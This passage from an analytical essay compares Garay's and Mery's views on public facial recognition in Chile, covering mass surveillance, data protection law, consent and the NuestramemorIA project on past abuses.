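In the Las Condes article, Garay says he does not think it would have been better if the system had worked and recognised 10,000 people instead of ten. Checking every passer-by treats everyone as a possible suspect, which he considers incompatible with the presumption of innocence. It also takes away people's control over their own faces, which they cannot change or leave at home. Greater accuracy would make this worse, because the authorities could follow more people more reliably. In 2019 he had already called a fully effective system an Orwellian dystopia,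 though he thought such a system was impossible.

Garay also argues that the municipal system was illegal. The Chilean data protection law then in force prohibited processing sensitive data unless a law authorised it or the person consented, with an exception for health benefits. Garay counts faces scanned for recognition as sensitive data, and no law authorised using them for mass surveillance. New legislation could remove this objection, but not his first one.

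Some of Garay's evidence about bias is weak. His 2019 report cites *Gender Shades* as proof that facial recognition has trouble identifying women of colour, but that study tested gender classification. This mistake doesn't undermine his main argument, because he would object even to a system that made no errors.

Mery builds such systems, yet his 2019 conditions partly overlap with this position. He and Garay both want legislation before the technology is used, with limits on operators and checks on the system's performance. If society decides to allow the technology, Garay wants such requirements to apply after installation as well. Mery also asks for the acceptance of the people shown, which operators could hardly obtain on a busy street. Read strictly, that condition would rule out most of what Derechos Digitales wants to ban.

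Mery treats low measured error rates as part of what could make a use of facial recognition acceptable, and he does not call for a ban in public space. But Garay holds that a good test result cannot justify scanning everyone who walks past. Someone who agrees with Garay about public space could still support NuestramemorIA, which searches existing records of past abuses and does not track people in their daily lives. Consent is difficult there too, because many of the people in the photographs are dead or disappeared, and others may be alive and unaware that anyone is looking for their faces.
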